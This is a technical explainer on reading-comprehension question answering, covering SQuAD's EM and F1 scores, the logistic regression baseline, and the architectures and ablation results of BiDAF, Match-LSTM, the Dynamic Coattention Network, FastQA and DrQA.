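| Several sentences | The question asks what collection some museum galleries hold; the passage names the galleries in one sentence and continues "They hold" in another. | 13.6% |
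| Ambiguous | The question asks for "the main goal" of criminal punishment; the passage mentions only "a major goal". | 6.1% |

Only two of the 100 CNN questions in Chen's sample required several sentences, compared with 13.6% of the questions in SQuAD. But the SQuAD figure includes questions where the reader only has to work out what a pronoun refers to, as in the museum example, and Rajpurkar wrote that this was often the case. The share that requires combining separate facts is therefore below 13.6%. SQuAD's larger improvement over CNN is in the quality of its questions. The Stanford group found only about 6% of them ambiguous, far below the share of bad questions in Chen's sample.

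### Exact match and F1

SQuAD has two scores. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of predicted answers identical to a reference answer given by a crowdworker. F1 gives partial credit for words that a predicted answer shares with a reference answer.

Before comparing two answers, the marking program removes differences that should not matter. Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, has a copy of the official script for SQuAD 1.1. The script changes all letters to lower case, deletes punctuation, deletes the words "a", "an" and "the", and removes extra spaces. It then splits each answer into words. If $A$ is the collection of words in the predicted answer and $R$ the collection in the reference answer, then

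$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|}$$

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,|A \cap R|}{|A| + |R|}$$

Precision is the share of predicted words that are in the reference, and recall is the share of reference words that are in the prediction. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. A system therefore cannot get a high F1 by returning the whole passage, which would have perfect recall but very poor precision. Word order does not affect the score, but repeated words count separately.

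In one case, two crowdworkers disagreed about whether the answer was "monsoon trough" or "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer answer is the reference, some possible predictions score as follows.

| Predicted answer | EM | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of a monsoon trough. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| monsoon trough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| the monsoon | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
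| movement of the monsoon trough in summer | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |

Without "the", the reference has four words. "Monsoon trough" has two of those words and no others, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 4), or about 0.67.

The Stanford group found that most disagreements between people were of this kind: one person included an inessential phrase and another left it out. To avoid penalising a system for such a choice, the script compares each prediction with every reference answer and keeps the best result. If $R_i$ is the set of reference answers to question $i$ and $a_i$ is the system's answer, its score on $N$ questions is

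$$\text{F1} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{r \in R_i} \text{F1}(a_i, r)$$

EM works the same way, with 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If another crowdworker had answered "monsoon trough", the second prediction in the table would score 1 on both measures. A question the system leaves unanswered scores 0.

These extra references raise scores considerably. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, marked the same predictions against one reference answer and then against all of them, an average of three per question. BiDAF's F1 rose from 73.3 to 80.8, and two later systems gained about as much. F1 scores can therefore be compared only if they were computed with the same number of references.

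### Do the scores agree with human judgement?

F1 counts every remaining word equally, although some words matter more than others. In an example from Bulian and colleagues, a question asks what is typical of Southern California's weather besides many sunny days. The reference answer is "infrequent rain". The answer "rain" is wrong but scores 0.67, the same as "monsoon trough" did. Another question asks what people commonly believe about the relationship between NP and co-NP, two classes of computing problem. The reference answer is "NP is not equal to co-NP", and "P is not equal to NP" scores above 0.8 even though it is a different claim.

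Correct answers can also score zero. One passage gives a rise in sea level as "0.5–1.4 m [50–140 cm]", and a system that answers in metres gets no credit if the reference answer is in centimetres. When a question asks whose army liberated Warsaw, "Napoleon" scores zero against "Napoleon's", because the script deletes the apostrophe and leaves "napoleons", a different word. Deleting punctuation also turns "1.4" into "14", so the script would treat the two numbers as the same.

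To measure the overall effect, Bulian and colleagues asked people to judge predictions that did not exactly match any reference. The raters saw the question, passage, reference and prediction. They accepted a prediction if it conveyed at least as much relevant information as the reference and added nothing misleading or superfluous. The table shows the results on the development set for BiDAF and two later networks, XLNet and LUKE, which had learned from large amounts of ordinary text before training on SQuAD.

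| System | EM | F1 | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6 | 80.8 | 83.3 |
| XLNet | 88.6 | 94.2 | 96.7 |
| LUKE | 89.8 | 95.0 | 96.8 |

EM was too low by 7 to 12 points and F1 by about 2, so on average F1 is a good estimate of how often an extractive system is right. It is less reliable for small differences between systems. LUKE scored more than a point higher than XLNet on EM, but the raters found them almost equally accurate. LUKE may only have been better at predicting where crowdworkers would start and end an answer.

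Both measures work much less well for systems that write their own answers. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, had eight language models answer questions from four other datasets and compared the EM and F1 scores with human judgements of 1,288 answers. The correlation with human judgement was 0.22 for EM and 0.40 for F1, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A model that writes "38 years" where the reference is "38" fails on EM, even though a person would probably accept the answer. When another language model did the marking, the correlation reached 0.85. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists EM and F1 as the standard measures for extractive question answering.

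### The logistic regression baseline

The Stanford group built a system with hand-designed features to show how hard the new questions were. The system took its candidate answers from a parser, which greatly reduced the number of spans to consider but capped its exact-match (EM) score on the development set at 77.3%.

Logistic regression gives each candidate a weighted sum of its features, with learned weights $\theta$, and turns the sums into probabilities with softmax:

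$$P(a \mid p, q) \propto \exp\left(\theta^{\top} \varphi(p, q, a)\right)$$

The features $\varphi$ include the candidate's length, its part of speech, and how many words its sentence shares with the question, with rarer words counting more.

The system used 180 million features, mostly of two kinds. Lexicalized features pair a particular word in the question with one in or near the candidate. For the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" and a sentence about water vapour that "falls under gravity", one feature records that the question has "cause" and that "under" is next to the candidate "gravity". If this pair often occurs with correct answers, the feature's weight rises, and the system in effect learns that "under" can indicate a cause. Dependency path features record the chain of grammatical links between the candidate and a word that also occurs in the question.

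The table shows results on the SQuAD 1.0 test set. The human score comes from marking one crowdworker's answers against the other crowdworkers' answers.

| System | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Sliding window | 12.5 | 19.7 |
| Sliding window with distance penalty | 13.0 | 20.0 |
| Logistic regression | 40.4 | 51.0 |
| People | 77.0 | 86.8 |

The sliding window is adapted from the MCTest program. On MCTest it answered more than half of the questions correctly, but each had only four answers to choose from.

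On the development set, F1 fell from 51.0 to 45.4 when the Stanford group removed the lexicalized features, to 46.4 when they removed the dependency paths, and to 35.8 when they removed both. Removing any other kind of feature lowered F1 by no more than 3 points. Removing the grammatical feature from Chen's classifier for the CNN questions had lowered its score by only 1.5 points, so grammar seems to matter more on SQuAD. The lexicalized features also caused serious overfitting. The system scored 91.7 on its training questions, largely because it had learned word pairs that didn't help with new ones.

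The Stanford group's system chose the right sentence 79.3% of the time, but its EM on the development set was only 40.0, so it missed the exact answer in about half of the cases where it had found the right sentence. The group concluded that most of the difficulty lay in finding the exact span within the sentence. That is true of their system, but partly because the parser's candidates left out more than a fifth of the correct spans. Finding the right sentence is also fairly easy when a passage has only a handful of them.

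Results varied greatly with the type of answer. The system reached an F1 of 72.1 on dates, where a passage usually offers few candidates, but only 46.5 on common noun phrases and 31.2 on verb phrases. People scored 93.9, 88.3 and 82.4 on the same types. Their scores also fell, though much less, on longer and looser phrases, whose boundaries are less obvious.

### Syntactic divergence

The Stanford group also wanted to know whether the system depended on questions being structured like the sentences in the passage. They defined syntactic divergence, which measures how much a question's grammar differs from that of the sentence containing its answer.

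One question is "What department store is thought to be the first in the world?" The matching sentence in the passage is "Bainbridge's is often cited as the world's first department store." The calculation starts from a word that occurs in both, here "first". A parser links each word to the word it depends on and labels the link with a grammatical role. The program follows these links from "first" to "what" in the question, and from "first" to the answer, "Bainbridge's", in the passage.

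| Text | Words on the path | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Question | first, thought, store, what | complement, subject, determiner |
| Sentence | first, store, cited, Bainbridge's | adjective, modifier, subject |

The divergence is the total number of points for the edits needed to turn one list of links into the other, where adding or deleting a link counts as 1 and replacing one counts as 2. Here the program replaces "complement" with "adjective" (2), adds "modifier" (1), keeps "subject" and deletes "determiner" (1), for a total of 4. If the texts share several words, the program does this for each of them and takes the lowest total. The Wittenberg question has a divergence of 0, because "who went to Wittenberg" and "students thronged to Wittenberg" have the same structure and the change of verb isn't counted.

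The logistic regression system did worse as divergence increased, while people did about equally well at every level. The Stanford group inferred that superficial differences do not distract a reader with deep understanding. They suggested using the size of the drop to judge whether a system generalizes in the right way.

A large drop is good evidence that a system relies on similar sentence structure, which is unsurprising here because many of this system's features compare grammatical paths. The lack of a drop is weaker evidence of understanding, because a program that answered every when-question with the nearest date would be unaffected by sentence structure without understanding the passage.

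By the time the Stanford group finished their paper, a neural network by Shuohang Wang and Jing Jiang had closed more than half of the gap between the logistic regression baseline and human performance.

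## How does BiDAF find the answer in a passage?

BiDAF (Bi-Directional Attention Flow) is a neural reader from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. It gives every word of the passage two probabilities, one of being the first word of the answer and one of being the last, and returns the most probable span. It takes the idea of predicting the two ends of a span from Wang and Jiang's network. BiDAF also computes attention both from the passage to the question and from the question to the passage, as does the Dynamic Coattention Network, which came out in the same month, November 2016.

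### Match-LSTM and the answer pointer

In *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer*, Wang and Jiang (2016) adapted Match-LSTM, a network they had built to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. Match-LSTM goes through the second sentence word by word and uses attention to find the related words in the first. Many SQuAD questions paraphrase a sentence of the passage, so Wang and Jiang replaced the first sentence with the question and the second with the passage.

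At each passage word, the network computes a weight for every question word and takes the weighted average of the question vectors. An LSTM receives this average together with the passage word's vector and keeps a running summary of how well the passage has matched the question so far. The weights at the next word depend partly on that summary. A second pass repeats the process from the end of the passage to the beginning. For the question "In what language were the classes given?", about a passage on Nikola Tesla's school years, the network gave "language" a high weight when it reached "German", the right answer.

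The answer pointer then selects the answer. Wang and Jiang tried two versions. The sequence version picks words from the passage one at a time until it picks a stop symbol, and nothing forces the words to be next to each other. The boundary version picks only a start $s$ and an end $e$ and returns everything between them:

$$P(s, e) = P(s)\,P(e \mid s)$$

On the development set, the boundary version scored 61.1 EM and 71.2 F1, against 54.4 and 68.2 for the sequence version. Searching for the most probable span of at most 15 words added 1.5 points of F1. The best single network scored 64.7 EM and 73.7 F1 on the test set. The boundary version was weakest on long answers, with an F1 of about 55 on answers of more than nine words, compared with about 72 on one-word answers.

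### The Dynamic Coattention Network

*Dynamic Coattention Networks For Question Answering* (Xiong, Zhong and Socher, 2016) describes a network that scores every passage word against every question word and uses the scores twice. For each question word, it turns the scores into attention weights over the passage and uses them to compute a summary of the passage. For each passage word, it computes weights over the question and uses them to average both the question vectors and the passage summaries. Each passage word therefore receives information about the question and about the parts of the passage that match it. When Xiong and colleagues replaced this with attention like Wang and Jiang's, F1 fell by 1.9 points.

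The network is called dynamic because it can revise its answer. It predicts a start and an end, feeds the vectors at those two positions into an LSTM, and predicts again. It stops when the prediction no longer changes or after four predictions. It took 2.7 rounds on average, and limiting it to one round lowered F1 by 1.6 points. In one case it alternated between "charged particle beam" and "particle beam weapons" without converging.

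A single network scored 66.2 EM and 75.9 F1 on the test set. Xiong and colleagues also tried a version without attention, in which one LSTM processed the question and then the passage. Its F1 was 41.9, below the 51.0 of the logistic regression baseline, which used hand-designed features.

### Layers one to three: words in context

BiDAF has six layers, which Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) describe in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*. The first three turn the words of the passage and the question into vectors.

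The **character layer** computes a vector from a word's spelling. It moves 100 filters along the word, each covering five characters at a time, and keeps each filter's strongest response. One filter might respond to "ville", a common ending for place names. This helps with rare names that have no ready-made word vector.

The **word layer** looks up each word's pretrained vector, which stays fixed during training. A small network then combines this vector with the one from the character layer into a single vector of 100 numbers.

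The **contextual layer** runs a bidirectional LSTM over the passage and the question separately. It produces a 200-number vector for each word, written $h_t$ for passage words and $u_j$ for question words.

To see what the contextual layer adds, Seo and colleagues looked up the passage words closest to certain question words. In the word layer, the closest words to "Where" included "it", "they" and "that". After the contextual layer, they included "Rotterdam", "area" and "location". For "When", the closest words changed from words like "after" and "before" to years such as 1945 and 1991. BiDAF learned such connections from the training questions, whereas Deep Read needed a hand-written rule for them.

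### Layer four: attention in both directions

The **attention flow layer** first computes a similarity score for each pair of a passage word and a question word:

$$S_{tj} = w^{\top}[h_t;\, u_j;\, h_t \odot u_j]$$

The semicolons mean that the vectors are joined end to end, and $w$ is a list of 600 learned weights. Without the product $h_t \odot u_j$, softmax would cancel out the passage word's part of the score, and every passage word would get the same weights over the question words. Seo and colleagues tested this version, and F1 on the development set fell from 77.3 to 69.7.

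They also tried the scoring formulas of two earlier readers. The bilinear term that Chen and colleagues introduced for the CNN questions reached 71.8, while the Attentive Reader's older $\tanh$ formula reached 76.4. The data and the rest of the network are different here, but the result is another reason to doubt that the bilinear term explains most of Chen's improvement.

BiDAF uses the scores in two ways. Seo and colleagues call the passage the context and the question the query, hence the names of the two kinds of attention. Context-to-query attention finds the question words most relevant to each passage word:

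$$a_t = \mathrm{softmax}_j(S_{tj}), \qquad \tilde{u}_t = \sum_j a_{tj}\, u_j$$

Query-to-context attention finds the passage words that closely match some question word. It takes the highest score of each passage word and applies softmax over the passage:

$$b = \mathrm{softmax}_t\left(\max_j S_{tj}\right), \qquad \tilde{h} = \sum_t b_t\, h_t$$

This toy example shortens the passage to "Tesla moved Prague" and the question to "Where Tesla", and uses made-up similarity scores.

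| Passage word | Score with "Where" | Score with "Tesla" | Context-to-query weights | Highest score | Query-to-context weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 0 | 3 | 0.05, 0.95 | 3 | 0.67 |
| moved | 1 | 0 | 0.73, 0.27 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Prague | 2 | 0 | 0.88, 0.12 | 2 | 0.24 |

For the first row, $e^0 = 1$ and $e^3 \approx 20.1$, so the context-to-query weights are 1/21.1 and 20.1/21.1, or about 0.05 and 0.95. For the last column, the highest scores of 3, 1 and 2 become 20.1, 2.7 and 7.4, which sum to 30.2, so "Tesla" gets 20.1/30.2, or 0.67.

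The context-to-query weights connect "Prague" mainly with "Where", which is useful because the question asks for a place. But the query-to-context weights are highest for "Tesla", which matches a name in the question but isn't the answer. The Attention Sum Reader uses attention weights as answer probabilities, so it would choose the wrong answer with these weights. BiDAF instead passes them to later layers, which have to find the place that goes with the matched name.

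Žukov-Gregorič (2018) points out in his thesis, *Towards a Question Answering View of Natural Language Processing*, that context-to-query attention uses all the scores in the table, whereas query-to-context attention discards most of them by taking the maximum. If query-to-context attention were computed the same way as context-to-query attention, it would give one passage summary per question word, and these would not line up with the words of the passage.

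The layer finally merges its results into one vector of 800 numbers for each passage word:

$$G_t = [h_t;\; \tilde{u}_t;\; h_t \odot \tilde{u}_t;\; h_t \odot \tilde{h}]$$

The four parts are the word's vector in context, the question vector weighted for that word ($\tilde{u}_t$), the product of those two vectors, and the product of the word's vector with the passage summary $\tilde{h}$. For "Prague", $\tilde{u}_t$ is 0.88 times the vector for "Where" plus 0.12 times the vector for "Tesla".

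### Why BiDAF does not compress the passage

The Attentive Reader condenses the passage into a single vector before it chooses an answer. Seo and colleagues call this early summarization and argue that it loses information. In BiDAF, a passage of 120 words still has 120 vectors after the attention layer, or 96,000 numbers in all. The summary $\tilde{h}$ is a single vector, but BiDAF adds it to the information about each word without replacing that information.

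Keeping a vector for each word in the passage also suits the task, because the output layer has to score every position as a possible start and end of the answer. Match-LSTM and the Dynamic Coattention Network keep these vectors too, so the feature distinguishes BiDAF more from readers built for cloze questions than from other SQuAD models.

BiDAF's attention has no memory, which distinguishes it more clearly from Match-LSTM. In Match-LSTM, the attention at one word depends on the running summary of the words before it, so an early mistake can affect later words. BiDAF computes all its attention weights directly from the table of similarities, and the next layer combines information across words. When Seo and colleagues computed attention inside that layer's LSTM instead, F1 fell from 77.3 to 73.6.

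### Layers five and six: choosing a span

The **modelling layer** runs a two-layer bidirectional LSTM over the merged vectors and produces a vector $M_t$ of 200 numbers for each passage word. The contextual layer had already combined information from neighbouring words, but without using the question. After the modelling layer, the vector for "Prague" can also reflect that "Tesla", a word matching the question, occurs two places earlier.

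The **output layer** computes the start probabilities $p^1$ and the end probabilities $p^2$:

$$p^1 = \mathrm{softmax}_t\left(w_1^{\top}[G_t; M_t]\right), \qquad p^2 = \mathrm{softmax}_t\left(w_2^{\top}[G_t; M^2_t]\right)$$

Another bidirectional LSTM computes $M^2$ from $M$. Unlike Wang and Jiang's pointer, BiDAF computes the end probabilities without first choosing a start.

Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how little probability the network gives to the correct positions. If the answer to question $i$ starts at $y_i^1$ and ends at $y_i^2$, the loss over $N$ questions is

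$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \log p^1_{y_i^1} + \log p^2_{y_i^2} \right)$$

To answer a question, the network chooses the start $k$ and end $l$ with the largest product $p^1_k\, p^2_l$, where the end cannot come before the start. Suppose the toy passage has these probabilities.

| Passage word | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| moved | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Prague | 0.45 | 0.40 |

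The most probable start is "Prague" and the most probable end is "Tesla", but a span cannot end before it starts. Of the six possible spans, "Prague" alone has the largest product, 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18. The product is 0.15 for "Tesla" alone and 0.12 for the whole passage, so the network outputs "Prague". The loss for this question is −(log 0.45 + log 0.40), or about 1.71. If training raised both probabilities to 0.9, the loss would fall to 0.21.

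A program can find the best span in one pass through the passage, without multiplying every pair of start and end probabilities. At each word, it multiplies that word's end probability by the highest start probability so far. For a passage of 120 words, this takes 120 multiplications instead of 7,260.

### Scores on SQuAD

BiDAF has about 2.6 million parameters, far fewer than the 180 million features of the logistic regression baseline. Training took about 20 hours on one graphics card. QANet later trained much faster because it did not use LSTMs.

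The table shows test-set scores from the SQuAD leaderboard on 6 December 2016. R-Net is a reader from Microsoft Research Asia. BiDAF's ensemble combined 12 separately trained copies of the model.

| System | Single EM | Single F1 | Ensemble EM | Ensemble F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40.4 | 51.0 | not reported | not reported |
| Match-LSTM | 64.7 | 73.7 | 67.9 | 77.0 |
| Dynamic Coattention Network | 66.2 | 75.9 | 71.6 | 80.4 |
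| R-Net | 68.4 | 77.5 | 72.1 | 79.7 |
| BiDAF | 68.0 | 77.3 | 73.3 | 81.1 |

BiDAF's ensemble scored higher than any other system, although a single R-Net model scored slightly higher than a single BiDAF model. On the development set, BiDAF correctly answered more than 86% of the questions that the logistic regression system got right. Seo and colleagues found no clear pattern in the ones BiDAF missed.

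They also removed or replaced parts of the network and measured the results on the development set.

| Version | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full BiDAF | 67.7 | 77.3 |
| No character vectors | 65.0 | 75.4 |
| No word vectors | 55.5 | 66.8 |
| No context-to-query attention | 57.2 | 67.7 |
| No query-to-context attention | 63.6 | 73.7 |

Removing context-to-query attention lowered both scores by about 10 points. Every passage word then got the same average of the question vectors, so the network could no longer connect "Prague" with "Where". Removing query-to-context attention lowered F1 by less than 4 points, which fits the toy example, where it mostly highlighted a name already in the question. The ready-made word vectors mattered as much as context-to-query attention, so much of BiDAF's ability to match different words with similar meanings came from text outside SQuAD.

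### BiDAF on the news questions

BiDAF needed only small changes to answer the CNN and Daily Mail questions. Each answer is a single marker, so Seo and colleagues dropped the end probabilities, excluded all words that were not markers, and added up the probabilities of every mention of an entity, as in the Attention Sum Reader. BiDAF's scores of 76.9% on CNN and 79.6% on the Daily Mail were the best published results for a single network at the time, and the Daily Mail score was higher than any ensemble's.

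To speed up training, BiDAF's developers cut each article into 19-word windows, one around each mention of an entity, and the LSTMs carried no information from one window to the next. BiDAF still set these records, which agrees with Chen's finding that one sentence is enough for nearly all the answerable CNN questions.

### What kinds of mistakes did it make?

Seo and colleagues took 50 random SQuAD questions on which BiDAF had failed to match a reference answer exactly, and sorted them by hand.

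| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise boundaries | 50% | BiDAF answered "1 to 7"; the reference was "articles 1 to 7". |
| Complicated or ambiguous grammar | 28% | Asked what people later found written by Luther, it answered "A piece of paper", not "his last statement". |
| Paraphrase | 14% | Asked for the first model of education in Australia, it answered "three-tier", not "primary education". |
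| Outside knowledge | 4% | Asked for the Roman numeral of the 50th Super Bowl, it answered "Super Bowl 50", not "L". |
| Several sentences | 2% | It answered with a sentence beginning "All of this", not with the things that "this" referred to. |
| Faulty splitting into words | 2% | Asked for the year of a man's death, it answered "1641-1679", because the program had treated the two years as one word. |

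Half of these errors were in where the answer started or stopped, but that figure depends heavily on who sorts them. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) asked ten people with experience building such readers to reproduce this category of boundary errors on the whole development set, using a tool that turns a definition into an automatic search. Their versions covered between 13.8% and 45.2% of BiDAF's errors, averaging 30.9%. One person allowed the answer to be off by up to two words at each end, while another required an F1 above 0.7. The participants were very confident that they had matched the original definition.

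When Bulian and colleagues asked people to rate BiDAF's answers, the raters accepted about two in five of those that EM counted as wrong. This is rough evidence that harmless differences in wording explain a large share of the errors, though perhaps not half.

Wu and colleagues also tested a common explanation for the more serious mistakes, that BiDAF finds the right type of answer but picks the wrong candidate. For example, when asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, BiDAF answers John Debney, who arranged the 1996 version, instead of Murray Gold. In 192 errors, the wrong answer had the same type as the right one and shared no words with it. When Wu and colleagues replaced the wrong answer in the passage with a meaningless symbol, BiDAF switched to the correct answer in 48% of these cases. In 29% it chose another wrong answer, almost always of the same type, and in the remaining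 23% it still chose the span that now contained the symbol. The competing candidate therefore directly caused about half of these errors, but the 192 cases made up only 5.7% of all BiDAF's errors.

### How much of this machinery does SQuAD need?

By the end of 2016, most readers for SQuAD had an elaborate layer for comparing the passage with the question. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, left that layer out. Their reader, FastQA, appends two numbers to the vector of each passage word. The first is 1 if the word occurs in the question and 0 otherwise. The second measures how similar the word is to the question words, and is higher when few other passage words are similar to them. A bidirectional LSTM then processes the passage, and a small network predicts the start and end of the answer.

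A basic version of this reader scored 58.2 F1 on the development set without the two numbers, 71.8 with the first and 74.9 with both. With character vectors as well, FastQA scored 68.4 EM and 77.1 F1 on the test set, almost the same as BiDAF. BiDAF's drop in score without context-to-query attention shows that the network needs to relate individual passage words to the question, though FastQA's results show that it can do much of this with a simple check for shared words.

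Weissenborn and colleagues then added a comparison layer to FastQA, and its test F1 rose to 78.9, higher than any single system reported at the time. On the development set, the larger version correctly answered 589 questions that FastQA missed, but missed 415 that FastQA got right. The researchers could not find any type of question on which the larger version was consistently better. FastQA was about twice as fast and used a quarter to half as much memory.

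They suspected that all these readers had mostly learned one rule of thumb, which was to choose a span of the right type near many of the question's words. For example, one question is about when building activity took place on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage lists two palaces and the church, each followed by its dates, so a reader can just pick the dates next to the church's name. The rule accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers they checked by hand and 35 of 55 errors.

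Hand-checking can favour the explanation a researcher already has in mind. Rondeau and Hazen (2018), in *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, instead used automatic measurements on the whole development set. They analysed six systems, the single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and two other readers. All six gave an exact answer to 56% of the questions, which they called easy, and none gave even a partly correct answer to 4%, which they called hard.

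They then tested which properties separated easy questions from hard ones, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The reading level of the text was almost useless, but the number of question words near the correct answer scored 0.70. The type of answer also mattered. Of the questions answered by a name, date or number, 72% were easy, compared with 44% of the others. Asked when Roman numerals would be used again for the Super Bowl, all six systems chose the only date in the passage, although the correct answer was "Super Bowl LI".

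Combining the number of nearby question words with the type of answer and the number of competing candidates gave 0.74. This supports the rule of thumb but leaves much unexplained, and Rondeau and Hazen doubted that the networks literally follow such a rule. If BiDAF relies on a similar rule, sentences that repeat the question's words next to a wrong answer should mislead it. Such distractor sentences do lower its score sharply.

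Danqi Chen and others built Document Reader at about the same time as FastQA, with a very similar design. It uses a few more hand-designed features and three LSTM layers instead of one, and scored slightly higher.

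## What happens when the reader must find the right text itself?

Every SQuAD question comes with the paragraph that answers it. Someone who types a question into a search engine has no such paragraph, so a practical system has to find one. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) describes DrQA, which answers questions from the whole of English Wikipedia. Its Document Retriever picks five articles out of 5,075,182, and its Document Reader searches them for the answer.

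Earlier systems of this kind, such as IBM's DeepQA, combined encyclopedias, news and databases, and relied on the same fact appearing in several places. DrQA uses only Wikipedia, where a fact may appear only once, so it depends much more on careful reading.

### Document Reader

Before any LSTM runs, Document Reader describes each passage word $p_i$ by a list of numbers with four parts:

- The word's ready-made vector. Training adjusts only the vectors of the 1,000 most frequent question words, such as "what" and "how", and leaves the rest fixed.
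- Three exact-match flags, which show whether the word occurs in the question as written, in lower case, or in its dictionary form, so that "provinces" matches "province".
- Its part of speech, its type if it is a name, and its frequency in the passage.
- An aligned question vector, which is an average of the question's word vectors that gives the most weight to words similar to $p_i$.

The network computes the aligned vector by attention:

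$$f_{\text{align}}(p_i) = \sum_j a_{ij}\, E(q_j), \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(r(E(p_i)) \cdot r(E(q_j))\right)$$

Here $E$ looks up a word's vector and $r$ is a small learned layer. If the passage has "vehicle" and the question has "car", most of the weight for "vehicle" goes to "car". BiDAF's context-to-query attention is similar, but it compares words after an LSTM has added context to their vectors, while Document Reader compares the word vectors without that context.

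Three layers of bidirectional LSTM then turn these lists into a vector $h_i$ for each passage word. A separate LSTM produces a vector $u_j$ for each question word, and the network averages these into a single question vector:

$$q = \sum_j b_j\, u_j, \qquad b_j = \mathrm{softmax}_j(w^{\top} u_j)$$

The weights $b_j$ reflect how important each question word is, whatever the passage contains. Two classifiers find the ends of the answer, using the bilinear term from Danqi Chen's earlier network for the CNN questions:

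$$P_{\text{start}}(i) \propto \exp(h_i^{\top} W_s\, q), \qquad P_{\text{end}}(i) \propto \exp(h_i^{\top} W_e\, q)$$

Document Reader lacks the additional LSTM layers that BiDAF has between its attention and its output. It also considers only spans that end at most 15 words after they start, which cuts the number of candidates in a 120-word passage from 7,260 to 1,800.

This simpler network scored 70.0 EM and 79.0 F1 on the SQuAD test set, about two points above BiDAF on both measures. A newer version of R-Net scored slightly higher on the leaderboard, with 71.3 EM and 79.7 F1.

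### Two ways of matching words

Chen, Fisch and colleagues removed parts of the word description and measured F1 on the development set.

| Version | F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full Document Reader | 78.8 | |
| No part of speech, name type or frequency | 78.0 | −0.8 |
| No exact-match flags | 77.3 | −1.5 |
| No aligned question vector | 77.3 | −1.5 |
| Neither flags nor aligned vector | 59.4 | −19.4 |

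Either kind of matching can largely replace the other. Identical words have identical vectors, so the aligned vector can pick up literal matches as well as similar words. Without either kind, the LSTMs process the passage with no information about the question, and the model compares the two only at the end, using each finished word vector and a single vector for the whole question. FastQA without its two matching numbers works the same way and scored almost the same, 58.2.

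The ablation therefore shows that a reader needs early information about which passage words relate to the question. It gives much less evidence that the reader needs a subtle measure of similarity, since matching related words such as "car" and "vehicle" adds only 1.5 points once the exact-match flags are included. SQuAD questions may repeat enough of the passage's words for literal matching to suffice, or the LSTMs may recover some of the paraphrases from the word vectors.

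### Document Retriever

Document Retriever involves no machine learning. It compares the question with every article by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), an old method that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. In its simplest form, the weight of word $w$ in article $d$ is

$$\text{weight}(w, d) = \text{count}(w, d) \times \log \frac{N}{n_w}$$

where $N$ is the number of articles and $n_w$ the number that contain $w$. Take the question "Who wrote the film Gigli?" If "Gigli" occurred in 50 of the 5,075,182 articles, each occurrence would count about 11.5. If "film" occurred in 500,000, it would count 2.3, and "the" would count almost nothing.

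Counting single words ignores their order, so the retriever also counts bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring words such as "live free" in the motto "Live Free or Die". Wikipedia contains too many different pairs to store each one, so a hash function, which turns any text into a number in a fixed range, assigns every pair to one of $2^{24}$ (about 16.8 million) bins. Different pairs sometimes share a bin, which makes the counts slightly less accurate, but limiting the number of bins keeps the search fast and its memory use low.

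The retriever's top five articles contained the answer to 77.8% of the SQuAD development questions, compared with 62.7% for Wikipedia's own search engine. Using bigrams raised the retriever's SQuAD figure by only 1.7 points, but on WikiMovies, a set of questions about films, it raised the figure from 54.4% to 70.3%.

The 77.8% is a generous count because any occurrence of the answer's text qualifies. For example, the answer to a question about the provinces of the Ottoman Empire is "32", and an article can easily contain that number without mentioning provinces.

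### Training data from known answers

The DrQA group also wanted a reader that could handle questions from other sources. WikiMovies and two more sets, CuratedTREC and WebQuestions, have questions and answers but no passages, so Document Reader could not train on them directly. The group produced the missing passages by distant supervision, which means letting a program label training examples by a rule instead of asking people to do it. For each question, the program went through these steps:

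1. Retrieve five Wikipedia articles with Document Retriever.
2. Discard every paragraph that does not contain the known answer, and any shorter than 25 or longer than 1,500 characters.
3. If the question contains names, discard paragraphs that lack them.
4. Compare the question with the 20 words around each occurrence of the answer, counting shared words and bigrams.
5. Keep up to five paragraphs with the most overlap, and drop the question if there is no overlap at all.

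For the *Gigli* question, whose known answer is Martin Brest, the program found a paragraph that describes the film as "written and directed by Martin Brest". It could not check whether a paragraph supported the answer, so some of its examples must be wrong. It also favoured paragraphs that repeat the question's words, which encourages a neural reader to rely on word matching. The method yielded 3,464 examples for CuratedTREC, 4,602 for WebQuestions, 36,301 for WikiMovies and an additional 71,231 for SQuAD.

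The table gives exact-match scores with all of Wikipedia to search. For the middle column, the group trained a reader on SQuAD and then adapted it to each dataset separately. For the multitask column, they trained one reader on all the datasets at once. YodaQA is an older system that also uses databases.

| Questions | SQuAD training only | Adapted separately | Multitask | YodaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
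| SQuAD | 27.1 | 28.4 | 29.8 | not reported |
| CuratedTREC | 19.7 | 25.7 | 25.4 | 31.3 |
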